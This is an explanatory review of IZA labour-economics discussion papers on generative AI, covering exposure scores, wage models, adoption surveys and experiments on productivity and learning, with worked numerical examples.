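# IZA discussion papers on generative AI and large language models at work

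## The IZA series and the methods its authors use

IZA discussion papers are working papers in labour economics, the study of jobs, wages and hiring. Authors circulate them before journal review, and each paper has a number, such as IZA DP No. 17554. The series is named after IZA, the institute that ran it from Bonn, Germany, until the end of 2025, and has more than 17,000 titles by IZA's count. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, a growing number of the papers have dealt with generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content) and its effects on work.

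### From Bonn to Luxembourg

According to IZA's own history, the Deutsche Post Foundation set up the institute in 1998 to do labour research and give policy advice. DHL Group, the former German postal company, supplied the funding. When that money stopped, the foundation decided to make grants for climate and sustainability projects instead of running research institutes. Its statement, IZA's *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025), set 31 December 2025 as the institute's closing date.

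The institute's network of more than 2,000 economists survived. In a letter to its members, IZA (2025) announced that the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), a public institute with about 200 staff, would take over the network and the paper series on 1 January 2026. The network is now called IZA@LISER, and the paper numbers continue in the same sequence.

Only network members may submit a paper. IZA's submission rules allow them to post the same work in other series, but not after a journal or book has published it, and they cannot withdraw a paper once it is online. An older FAQ for contributors shows that IZA did little refereeing. IZA relied mainly on the restriction to members to maintain quality, though it reserved the right to reject papers. The quality of any one paper therefore depends mostly on its authors. The cover pages carry a warning that the work is often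 preliminary and that the opinions belong to the authors, since IZA takes no policy positions. LISER's *Legal Notice* repeats both points. A headline such as "IZA finds that AI destroys jobs" would therefore wrongly attribute a paper's findings to IZA.

In April 2024 IZA created the Award for Innovative Research on a Pressing Public Issue, a yearly prize of 5,000 euros for the best discussion paper on a set topic, and chose AI as the topic for 2024 to 2026 (IZA, 2024). The first award, announced in February 2025, went to Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024) for *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (DP 17554). The paper studies AI described in European patents up to 2018, such as data analytics and predictive maintenance, which predates generative AI. Gathmann and colleagues also issued the same study through the Centre for Economic Policy Research and through CESifo in Munich.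 IZA says its plans for future prizes are still in development.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The prize-winning paper, like many of the papers on ChatGPT, uses the task approach, which treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payments, answers the tax office and explains the figures to the owner. Software that enters the invoices does not necessarily end the job. The other tasks fill more of the week, and new ones may appear. Whether the employer needs fewer bookkeepers depends partly on how much more bookkeeping people want once it is cheaper.

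In the IZA discussion paper *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor explains why economists needed the task approach. Their standard models treated the division of tasks between people and machines as essentially fixed, so they were poorly suited to analyzing technology that moves tasks from one to the other.

Gathmann and colleagues measured each worker's bundle of tasks directly, using a German survey that asked workers in 2006, 2012 and 2018 which of seventeen tasks they performed. A worker who does four of them, two of them routine (such as operating a machine or checking quality), has a routine share of 50 percent. They then related these shares to a running total of the AI patents that each worker's industry could use. An increase in AI exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, raised the routine share by about 1 percentage point and lowered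 the share of abstract tasks, such as research and planning, by about as much. Workers gathered and documented less information and monitored machines and processes more. The routine share fell with exposure to robots.

They traced careers in German social security records from 2004 to 2021 and found modest effects. The same rise in exposure cut the days people were employed over five years by about 0.5 percent. Workers without a university degree lost about 2.5 percent of their earnings over that time, while graduates who stayed with their employer gained about 1.5 percent. A patent total measures what an industry could use rather than what its firms have installed, though industries with higher totals also advertise more jobs requiring AI skills.

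Researchers needed another measure for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and the main kind of generative AI in the series. An LLM is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. It picks one, partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same request can produce different answers. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (DP 18070, August 2025), the economist Nikos Askitas compares this process with the autoregressive models familiar to economists, which forecast a series, such as unemployment, from its own past values. He also warns that the fluency of the result is easy to mistake for agency.

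Which tasks could such a program speed up? Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, gave an early answer that shaped much of what followed. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and had human raters, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, sort the work into three classes:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM saves little or no time, or lowers the quality of the work.
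- E1, direct exposure: an LLM alone could cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: an LLM alone could not do this, but software built on top of one could.

An occupation's score then combines the share of its tasks in E1 with the share in E2:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Tasks that need added software (E2) count for half because that software requires extra investment. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four need added software, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The authors also report a lower bound that excludes E2 tasks and an upper bound that counts them in full, which would be 0.3 and 0.7 in this example. They gave tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplementary ones. If only the three directly exposed tasks in the example were core, the score would rise to about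 0.62.

Eloundou and colleagues used this formula to estimate that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half. Higher-paid occupations tended to score higher. These are estimates of technical possibility from early 2023, when the raters were thinking of GPT-3.5-generation models, and they do not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the 50 percent threshold was "somewhat arbitrary" and that their raters knew LLMs well but not the occupations. Barbers scored as fairly exposed because the scoring ignored how much each task matters to the job.

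The scores have nevertheless remained in use. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call them a central input to the debate on the future of work, but object that they are not always presented with the limits the original authors named. Later studies tested the separate question of whether people in high-scoring occupations actually use AI more.

### Comparing changes

An exposure score describes only possible effects, so economists often estimate actual effects with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The numbers below are invented.

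| Monthly job advertisements (invented) | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters (more exposed) | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Plumbers (less exposed) | 50 | 45 | −5 |

Copywriters lost twenty advertisements, and plumbers lost five, presumably for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as a weaker economy. If copywriters would have lost five for the same reasons, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is −20 − (−5) = −15, rather than −20.

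The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. If firms had cut their advertising budgets in the same months, copywriting would have shrunk anyway, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the loss to AI. The result also depends on whether "parallel" means losing the same number of advertisements or the same percentage. The effect of −15 assumes that copywriters would have lost the same number as plumbers. If they would instead have lost the same percentage, which is 10 percent or ten advertisements, the effect shrinks to −10.

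If the groups moved together before the event, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. Researchers often check this with an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups separately for each month before and after the event. They can also repeat the calculation with a false event date, for which a sound method should find no effect.

A classroom study by Stefani Milovanska-Farrington and Caleb Tomberlin (DP 18522) uses the method in its simplest form. According to IZA@LISER's *New IZA DPs* (2026), the study compared the change in test scores among economics students who prepared with a guided AI assignment with the change among students who did not, and found that learning with AI did not necessarily improve exam results. The comparison assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the assignment, which fails if keener students were more likely to do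 it.

### The series' own abstracts

In *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (DP 18062), Askitas (2025) uses 16,201 abstracts from the IZA series, from 2010 onwards, to study how economists changed after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT became available to economists everywhere at about the same time, so there was no obvious unaffected group, and Askitas had to rely mostly on comparing abstracts from before and after the release.

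Askitas sets the dividing line at March 2023 and describes this as the public release of "ChatGPT-3.5". But ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022, and a chart in the paper marks the two dates separately. Askitas probably means OpenAI's March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model for developers to build into their own products. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes it as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product", and The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) reported the release on 1 March. The March date is an odd choice for studying people who polish abstracts in a browser, since they had already had ChatGPT for three months, and papers from those months count as "before". However, papers take time to get from draft to series, so the effects of a November launch could be expected to appear in roughly spring 2023.

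Three text measures changed after that date, with controls for a steady time trend, subject codes, number of authors and several other features. The average word grew by 0.089 characters, from a base of about 5.4. That adds about 18 characters to a 200-word abstract, the equivalent of changing "show" to "demonstrate" two or three times. The ratio of distinct words to all words, which measures how varied the vocabulary is, rose by about 0.009. The Flesch score, which rates text with short words and sentences as easier to read, fell by 2.45 points. Askitas concedes that such indices may not capture how hard an economics abstract is to read.

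The event study tracked abstracts by their authors' institutions, month by month, from a year before March 2023 to almost two years after. Vocabulary became clearly more varied. Word length rose by 0.0495 with a standard error (the margin of statistical noise) of 0.0255, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, although Askitas marks it as significant. Every institution crosses the cutoff in the same month, so this is a before-and-after comparison, and anything else that changed economists' prose in 2023 would also affect the results. The baseline months, February and March 2023, also come after ChatGPT's launch.

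For the similarity test, Askitas took 100 abstracts from before the cutoff and 100 from after it and had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve each one, using three differently worded instructions and repeating the process ten times. If authors had already run their abstracts through an LLM, a second pass should change less. The newer abstracts did change less, needing about 19 fewer single-character edits to become their improved versions and sharing slightly more of their words with them.

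To estimate the rate of LLM use from the shift in style, Askitas took abstracts from 2010 to 2020 and treated March 2018 as if it were ChatGPT's release date. The original abstracts showed no jump in word length at that date. Replacing all the later abstracts with LLM-improved versions produced a jump of 0.51 characters, and replacing 16 percent of them produced a jump of about 0.09, the size of the real shift. Askitas considers 16 percent a lower bound on use, arguing that real authors edit the LLM's output, which makes the shift smaller. This holds only if LLMs caused the entire real shift.

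A second estimate, of 19 percent, is less reliable. It comes from a classifier that Askitas trained to tell original abstracts from LLM-improved ones. The classifier got 97 percent of its test cases right. The average probability it gave an abstract of being LLM-improved rose 19 points, from 13 percent in 2010–2020 to 32 percent after March 2023. But the 95 percent confidence interval printed beside that figure runs from 7.9 to 12.0 points, which does not include 19, and Askitas does not explain the discrepancy.

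Even the lowest of these figures is far above what authors disclose. Only 5.3 percent of the papers after March 2023 mention generative AI tools, including papers that study them, and a targeted search for authors who disclosed AI help with their writing found none. Askitas's own paper acknowledges on its first page extensive use of OpenAI's software in the research, drafting and coding.

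## Which occupations are exposed, and what models predict for wages

There are several exposure scores besides the one by Eloundou and colleagues, and they do not always identify the same workers as exposed. To predict wages from any of these scores, economists also need a model of how employers and workers respond when AI changes part of a job. Two IZA papers from April 2026 offer such models, and their predictions are rather different.

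### Two scores in Latin America

Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Transformations in Latin America* (DP 17746), studied who holds exposed jobs in Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru. They used two scores that economists built before ChatGPT appeared and that cover AI more broadly, not just LLMs.

For the first measure, Edward Felten and colleagues started from AI's progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests in fields such as image recognition and strategy games. With help from computer science PhD students, they linked each field to 52 human abilities. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities where AI has advanced. For the second, Michael Webb extracted verb–noun pairs such as "diagnose disease" from patent titles and looked for similar pairs in the descriptions of each occupation's tasks.

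Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega linked both scores to surveys from 2011 to 2017, in which workers described their education, skills and daily tasks. The table shows the difference each characteristic makes to a worker's score in the pooled Latin American sample, holding the others constant. The scores have no natural unit, so only the signs and relative sizes of the differences matter. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

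| Characteristic | Benchmark score, men | Benchmark score, women | Patent score, men | Patent score, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | +0.189 | +0.177 | +0.070 | +0.137 |
| Much managing | +0.041 | +0.084 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Much physical work | −0.082 | −0.052 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Much client contact | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.035 | −0.012 |
| Aged 18–25 | −0.061 | n.s. | −0.062 | n.s. |

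The only clear result is that highly educated workers are more exposed on both scores. The gap is wider than in the richer countries of the OECD, where higher education adds 0.099 for men and 0.125 for women on the benchmark score. Many of the other results depend on which score is used. Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega stress that women with managerial skills are especially exposed, but in the pooled sample this holds only on the benchmark score. Their abstract also describes younger workers as more exposed, but young men score lower on both measures, and young women score about the same as older women.

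The paper also relates exposure to job growth in five of the countries over roughly a decade. More exposed occupations grew faster, but exposure had no clear relation to average wages. Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega report that one more unit of the patent score is associated with 1.29 percent more employment growth. But their regression uses the logarithm of employment, so a coefficient of 1.29 means that even a tenth of a unit is associated with about 14 percent more. An association that large probably reflects wider economic change over the decade. ChatGPT can hardly explain it, since the surveys end between 2019 and 2023.

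These scores rank workers but do not measure the share of jobs exposed. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank separately estimated that 26 to 38 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean are exposed to generative AI, according to the ILO's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*. Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports high exposure for 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4 percent in low-income ones. In high-income countries, the figure is 8.5 percent for women and 3.9 percent for men. The review also finds that the various scores increasingly agree that better-paid occupations are more exposed.

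### Checking the scores against Danish firms

All these figures describe what AI could do. *Who Adopts AI?* (DP 18515), by Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), compares several scores with what Danish firms report doing. Statistics Denmark surveyed private firms with at least five employees and received 2,326 completed questionnaires in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024, a response rate of about a fifth. The researchers linked these to administrative registers, which record the occupation, education and wages of each firm's employees. Larger firms were more likely to answer, and respondents averaged 90 employees, compared with 36 among all such firms. Reweighting reduced the average to 38.

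In separate surveys of 1,725 and 1,648 residents aged 18 to 64, workers' reports of AI use closely matched those of the firms.

Pulito and colleagues used each firm's mix of occupations to see which exposure scores best predicted adoption. Felten's benchmark score did better than Webb's patent score and the LLM score of Eloundou and colleagues. Pulito and colleagues describe the differences as substantial, even though every score is based on the same list of occupations.

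This is some reason to trust the benchmark columns in the Latin American table where the two scores disagree, though Danish firms are a poor proxy for Peruvian ones. It is weaker evidence against the LLM score, because the paper's main definition of adoption covers machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition, with generative AI as a separate category. A score designed for LLMs could predict poorly which factories install machine vision and still predict well which employees use ChatGPT. The two kinds of AI do appear in different firms, with the first more common where many employees are science and engineering graduates and generative AI more common where many are graduates in other subjects.

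A further problem with LLM-assigned scores is that another LLM might rate the same tasks differently. Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico address this by repeating the ratings with several models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (NBER 35110). Greiner (2026) lists the paper among the new working papers of April 2026 in *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-04*.

### Why colleagues in one job can gain and lose

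Even a perfect exposure score would not determine the effect on wages. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (DP 18565), model how pay changes when AI takes over some of a job's tasks but the job survives. Technology has changed many jobs this way before. After the power loom arrived, for example, large numbers of weavers kept working but spent more of their time fixing machines and coordinating several looms.

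In the model, a worker has to do every task in the occupation, including the ones they do badly. Each task takes up a share of the working day that depends on its importance to the occupation. Workers differ in their skill at each task, and they tend to choose the occupation that makes the most of their strengths, which economists call sorting by comparative advantage. Apart from chance variation, the wage is then:

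log wage = occupation's base pay + sum over all tasks of (share of time × skill)

Suppose AI takes over a task that filled a fifth of the day. The worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks in proportion to their old shares, so a task that used to take 40 percent of the day now takes 50 percent. This changes the worker's log wage by:

share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

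In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben are clerks in the same office. Both spend half their time processing records and half dealing with clients. AI then takes over the records completely. Base pay is zero to keep the sums short.

| Illustration | Skill at records | Skill with clients | Log wage before | Log wage after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
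| Ben | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

Anna's wage falls by about 22 percent and Ben's rises by about 28 percent, after converting from logarithms. They had the same job, exposure score and pay. Anna was best at the task that AI took over, while Ben now spends the whole day on what he does best.

Cheap record processing also affects Anna's and Ben's wages equally, through the occupation's base pay. It lets each clerk get more done, but if clerical work becomes plentiful, its price may fall. If the net effect added 0.1 to both log wages, Anna would still lose 0.15 overall and Ben would gain 0.35.

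People's skill at each task is hard to measure because no dataset records it, so Freund and Mann infer it from careers. In a draft from August 2025, they illustrate this with software engineers, who code, and economists, who code and write. If someone has worked as both, their engineering wage reveals their skill at coding, and their wage as an economist then reveals their skill at writing. A career spent only as an economist is also informative, because a brilliant coder would probably have chosen engineering.

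They applied this logic to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which tracks a group of Americans' jobs and wages over their careers. To get the time shares, they sorted about 19,000 task descriptions from O\*NET into 38 groups and had an LLM write time diaries for each occupation. They then estimated the distribution of skills that makes the observed careers and wages most likely.

The estimated model passes several checks, including reproducing the rise in pay for social skills that earlier research found in the decades around 2000. The fit is looser in places. For example, the model produces a correlation of −0.34 between social and manual skills, while earlier studies put it at −0.6 to −0.4. Freund and Mann still present this as a match in their slides for a June 2026 conference in Tokyo.

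For the AI scenario, Freund and Mann again used work by Eloundou and colleagues, this time their ratings of which tasks an LLM could fully automate. If the raters judged 30 percent of the tasks in a group automatable, AI takes over 30 percent of that group's work in every occupation. Most of the automated work is information processing. Freund and Mann call this an "if-then analysis", meaning that they work out the consequences of automation without forecasting how much will happen.

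In the scenario, moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average, while high exposure lowers them. Moderately exposed workers tend to lose a side task and can concentrate on what they do best. In highly exposed occupations, AI takes over the task that many people chose the job for. The exposure ratings predate today's models, which can automate more, so some occupations that gain in the scenario may now be among those that lose.

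Low earners do better than high earners because AI lowers the reward for analytical skills, which are most common near the top of the wage scale. The rewards for social skills and skilled manual work rise. The gap is small, though, and the slides chart an average change of between about −1 and +3 percent at each point of the wage scale. When Freund and Mann hold the tasks within each job fixed, the low earners' advantage disappears and average wages are lower.

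Individual results vary far more. Freund and Mann plot them on a scale from −0.4 to +0.2 log points, or from a loss of about a third to a gain of about a fifth. Their prediction of who gains and loses most has changed between versions. In the August 2025 draft, the main losers were specialists in information processing who left highly exposed office jobs, and the largest gains went to people who moved into those jobs. In the June 2026 slides, people who stay in their jobs have both the largest losses and the largest gains. Moving would not help the losers, because AI has devalued the same skill in the other jobs they would consider. The mechanism is the same in both versions, but this reversal is a reason for caution about any claim that a particular group will lose.

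The model also assumes that skills never change. If Anna could become good with clients in a year, most of her loss would be temporary. The model predicts that the wages of people who were best at the automated task will fall behind those of others in the same job. Wage records of colleagues before and after their employer adopts AI could test this, if someone had measured each person's skill at the task beforehand.

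### When adequate work becomes cheap

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (DP 18574), leave the division of tasks alone and look at effort. In their model, a worker who makes a high effort always produces good output, and one who makes a low effort produces it only some of the time. The employer can see the output but not the effort. It can refuse to pay for poor output but cannot fine the worker. Careful work is therefore only worth the worker's while if the pay for good output is at least:

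(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) ÷ (1 − chance that low effort succeeds)

The employer must also match what the worker could get elsewhere. If all this is too expensive, the employer can accept low effort and pay a flat, low wage. Fahn and colleagues call the first arrangement a good job, with discretion and responsibility for quality, and the second a bad job, with a narrow, standardized role.

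Their central assumption is that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. A chatbot can draft a decent report in seconds, but someone still has to check it properly. Another illustration uses invented numbers. Good output is worth 80 to the employer, low effort produces it half the time, and the worker's best alternative is worth 5. AI cuts the cost of low effort from 10 to 2 and of high effort from 30 to 28.

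| Illustration | Wage | Employer's profit | Worker's wage minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good job, before AI | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Bad job, before AI | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Good job, with AI | 52 | 28 | 24 |
| Bad job, with AI | 7 | 33 | 5 |

Before AI, the employer offers the good job. With AI, if the wage stayed at 40, coasting would yield the worker 18 on average, compared with 12 for careful work. The employer would have to pay 52 to prevent coasting, so it switches to the bad job. Both are worse off than before AI, as profit falls from 40 to 33 and the worker's net gain falls from 10 to 5.

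An employer in this position would rather keep AI out, but Fahn and colleagues argue that it often cannot, because workers can easily use chatbots unnoticed. They cite a survey in which only about 40 percent of firms bought LLM subscriptions, while employees at over 90 percent of firms used personal AI tools for work. An individual worker gains from using AI because it saves effort, as long as the pay scheme stays the same.

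The employer's choice depends on the worker's alternatives. If the best alternative in the example were worth 15 instead of 5, even the bad job would have to pay 17, and the employer would keep the good job. Fahn and colleagues therefore think unemployment benefits can protect the quality of jobs. But when good jobs become less profitable across a whole labour market, firms may advertise fewer vacancies, which worsens workers' alternatives and leads more employers to switch to bad jobs. Under some conditions, total employment also falls.

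The evidence for the central assumption is indirect. Fahn and colleagues rely on studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped weaker workers most. But those studies compare people of different ability, while the assumption concerns careful and careless work by the same person. If AI were as good at checking work as at drafting it, it could reduce the effort of careful work more than that of careless work. Good jobs would then become cheaper to offer, and the prediction would reverse.

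Fahn and colleagues predict that performance pay will shrink for people whose tasks have not changed, at least where other jobs are scarce, and that pay differences within a job will narrow. Payroll records that separate bonuses from basic pay could help test the prediction about performance pay. In the Freund and Mann model, AI can lead colleagues who were paid equally to earn different wages, as it did with Anna and Ben. A study that tracked wages and task changes within single occupations could show which effect is stronger.

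## Surveys and experiments on use, productivity and skill gaps

Both wage models assume that people use AI at work. Exposure scores only partly predict who does, so economists have also surveyed workers about their use of it and run experiments on how it affects their performance.

### Danish workers a year after ChatGPT

In *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (DP 16992), Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 100,000 workers in Denmark between November 2023 and January 2024. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks, and about 29 percent responded. Half had used ChatGPT, though many had only tried it. Use ranged from 79 percent of software developers to 34 percent of financial advisers. In a July 2024 revision, they report that 40 percent had used it for work and 24 percent for a task central to their job.

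Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT, and the gap was still 17 points among colleagues with similar tasks at the same workplace. Users were younger and less experienced than non-users, but they had earned slightly more even before ChatGPT existed.

Humlum and Vestergaard built an experiment into the survey to test whether some workers didn't use ChatGPT because they underestimated it. Each worker looked at six typical tasks from their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for each. This is Eloundou and colleagues' test for direct exposure. A randomly chosen group then saw their own answers next to expert assessments, with a short explanation of each. The expert assessments came largely from a GPT model. Humlum and Vestergaard then rated all 66 tasks themselves, agreed with the model on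 every one, and consulted Danish industry specialists. The ratings referred to GPT-3.5, which the free version of ChatGPT used at the time.

The information moved the workers' estimates about 15 percent of the way toward the experts'. More than half of this shift remained two weeks later, but the informed workers had not used ChatGPT any more than the others.

Beliefs and use were only loosely connected to begin with. Workers whose estimates were 10 points higher planned only about 2 points more use. At that rate, a 6-point shift in beliefs would raise use by little more than 1 point. The follow-up could easily have missed an effect that small, because only about a third of those who completed the first survey also completed the second.

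Other obstacles seem to have mattered more. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve their time on a task, 50 to 60 percent still did not plan to use it. The most common reasons were a need for training (43 percent) and employer restrictions (35 percent). Fewer than a tenth said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Workers may have wanted training a little less than they said, as 55 percent of participants signed up for an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their job and 18 percent eventually clicked on it.

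### Why Americans use AI more than Europeans

For *Mind the Gap* (DP 18521), Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran the same online survey twice in the United States and six European countries, in May and June 2025 and in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32 percent of European workers. The European figures ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in the United Kingdom.

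Americans also spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap widened between the two rounds, as American use rose by 3.6 percentage points while use in Germany, France and Italy rose by about one point at most.

Bick and colleagues first asked how much of the gap in AI use between countries comes from differences in their mix of workers and firms. They used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a difference between two groups into a part explained by their make-up and a remainder. For example, university graduates are about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers. If 40 percent of workers had degrees in one country and 30 percent in another (invented numbers), education would account for 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points of the gap.

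Differences in age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap in AI use between the European countries and the US. In Sweden they accounted for the whole gap, but British workers would use AI even less if Britain had the American mix of workers and firms.

Most of the remainder disappears once the calculation includes employers' encouragement to use AI. Among people whose employers had provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 percent of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 percent of those who were not. Employer-provided tools also predicted more use, but training did not once Bick and colleagues accounted for encouragement and tools. This fits poorly with the accounts of the Danish workers who said they lacked training.

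Bick and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, so encouragement may not be the cause. Employers probably encourage AI most where it is already useful, and people who use it may be more likely to remember being encouraged. Bick and colleagues also find that firms that reward good performance do more to promote AI, and suggest that both practices could reflect a deeper trait of the organization.

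Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms and 4 percent of EU firms reported using AI to produce goods or services. When the European survey asked about a list of AI technologies used for any purpose, the EU figure was 20 percent. The US Census Bureau broadened its question to cover any business function in November 2025 and got 17 percent. Bick and colleagues think the US figure would be closer to 34 percent if measured the European way.

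### From hours saved to economic growth

Bick and colleagues asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. On average, users reported saving 5.8 percent of their working time, or about 2.3 hours in a 40-hour week. In the US, 37.1 percent of workers had used AI that week and saved 6.1 percent of their time, so the saving across all workers was:

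0.371 × 6.1 percent ≈ 2.3 percent

The average for the six European countries was 1.4 percent.

These are people's own guesses, so Bick and colleagues compared them with eight experimental and similar studies, in which AI raised productivity by 5 to 96 percent, or 31 percent on average. The 5.8 percent is much lower because it covers the whole working week, most of which people spent without AI. For each hour they spent using it, they reported saving 0.6 hours, about double the experimental average. Bick and colleagues consider the figures broadly consistent, but the range of 5 to 96 percent is so wide that this is a weak test.

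If people are saving this much time, productivity should be growing faster in industries that use more AI. Bick and colleagues compared growth in output per worker with the share of firms using AI in 2025 across ten broad industries in 29 European countries, allowing for differences in average growth between countries and between industries. An extra 10 percentage points of AI adoption was associated with 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points more productivity growth in total from 2022 to 2024. They found no such relation for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI. In the US, an extra 10 percentage points in the share of an industry's workers using AI was associated with 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. They found no clear relation between AI use and employment in Europe or the US.

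Bick and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the growth. Another reason for caution is that the industry figures imply a US productivity advantage of about 3.2 points over the European countries since 2022, while the hours people say they save would account for only 0.5 to 1.3 points. AI may help firms in ways that workers do not notice, but it seems more likely that industries that were improving anyway adopted AI sooner. The European adoption figures date from 2025, after the growth that adoption is supposed to explain.

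### Do weaker workers catch up?

Generative AI may narrow the performance gap between stronger and weaker workers when both use it, an effect called skill compression. The idea goes back to Noy and Zhang (2023), who found in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT helped professionals write faster and better, with the largest gains for the less skilled.

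Most of the later experiments that Bick and colleagues review found similar results, but there are exceptions. Otis and colleagues gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser built on GPT-4. The adviser raised revenue by 15 percent among those whose businesses had been doing well and lowered it by 10 percent among those who had been struggling. The two groups got similar advice but chose to act on different parts of it.

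Studies inside a firm can also miss much of the productivity gap between education levels, because employers have already selected people with similar education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34851, not an IZA paper). They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, with different levels of education, and gave them all the same business problem-solving task online, with pay tied to performance. A randomly chosen group had help from a GPT-based assistant.

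Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (SD) higher. With AI, the gap was 0.139 SD. The share of the gap that closed is therefore:

(0.548 − 0.139) ÷ 0.548 = 0.409 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 0.75, or three quarters

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group would outperform about 71 percent of the less educated group without AI and about 56 percent with it. Both groups did better with AI, but the gap narrowed because the less educated group gained 0.409 standard deviations more.

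In the experiment, the researchers decided who got the assistant. In ordinary workplaces, university graduates are much more likely to use AI, which works against compression. Suppose that half of the more educated and a quarter of the less educated use it, a difference of 25 points like the one Bick and colleagues found. Suppose also that AI raises the performance of the more educated users by 0.2 SD, and so that of the less educated users by 0.609 SD. Averaged over everyone, including non-users, the gap would be:

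0.548 + (0.5 × 0.2) − (0.25 × 0.609) ≈ 0.50

So the gap would shrink by less than a tenth instead of by three quarters. If AI helped the more educated users by more than about 0.41 SD, the gap would grow, even though each less educated user would still gain more than each more educated one.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Cruces and colleagues also gave participants a follow-up exercise without AI, and the education gap was still there. Contractor and Reyes (2026) summarize the experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the October revision of a July IZA paper (DP 18792), and report that less educated participants kept some of their gains. But most of the narrowing of the gap seems to require access to the assistant.

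Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment on what people retain, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on the screen, which about 70 percent of them used. All the students then took a test without aids, and returned about a week later for another unaided test and essay.

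In the July version, Contractor and Reyes reported that the AI group scored 0.27 SD higher on the first test and kept about 76 percent of its lead a week later. In the October revision, they put the first lead at 0.28 SD but reported that it fell from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points, which is only 54 percent of its original size. The later lead still equals 0.21 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. It is not quite statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.068).

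On the first test, students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules, and excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. No students or proctors reported violations in the second session a week later, so that result, though less precise, is probably less distorted by rule-breaking.

Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs to see how students used ChatGPT. Students who mainly asked it to explain things still scored above those without AI a week later, while students who had it write for them lost their advantage in essay quality. This fits the common view that AI helps people learn when it acts as a tutor and not when it does the work. In the October version, however, only 9 percent of AI users, about seven people, were in the group that had it write for them. Students also chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been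 keener to learn.

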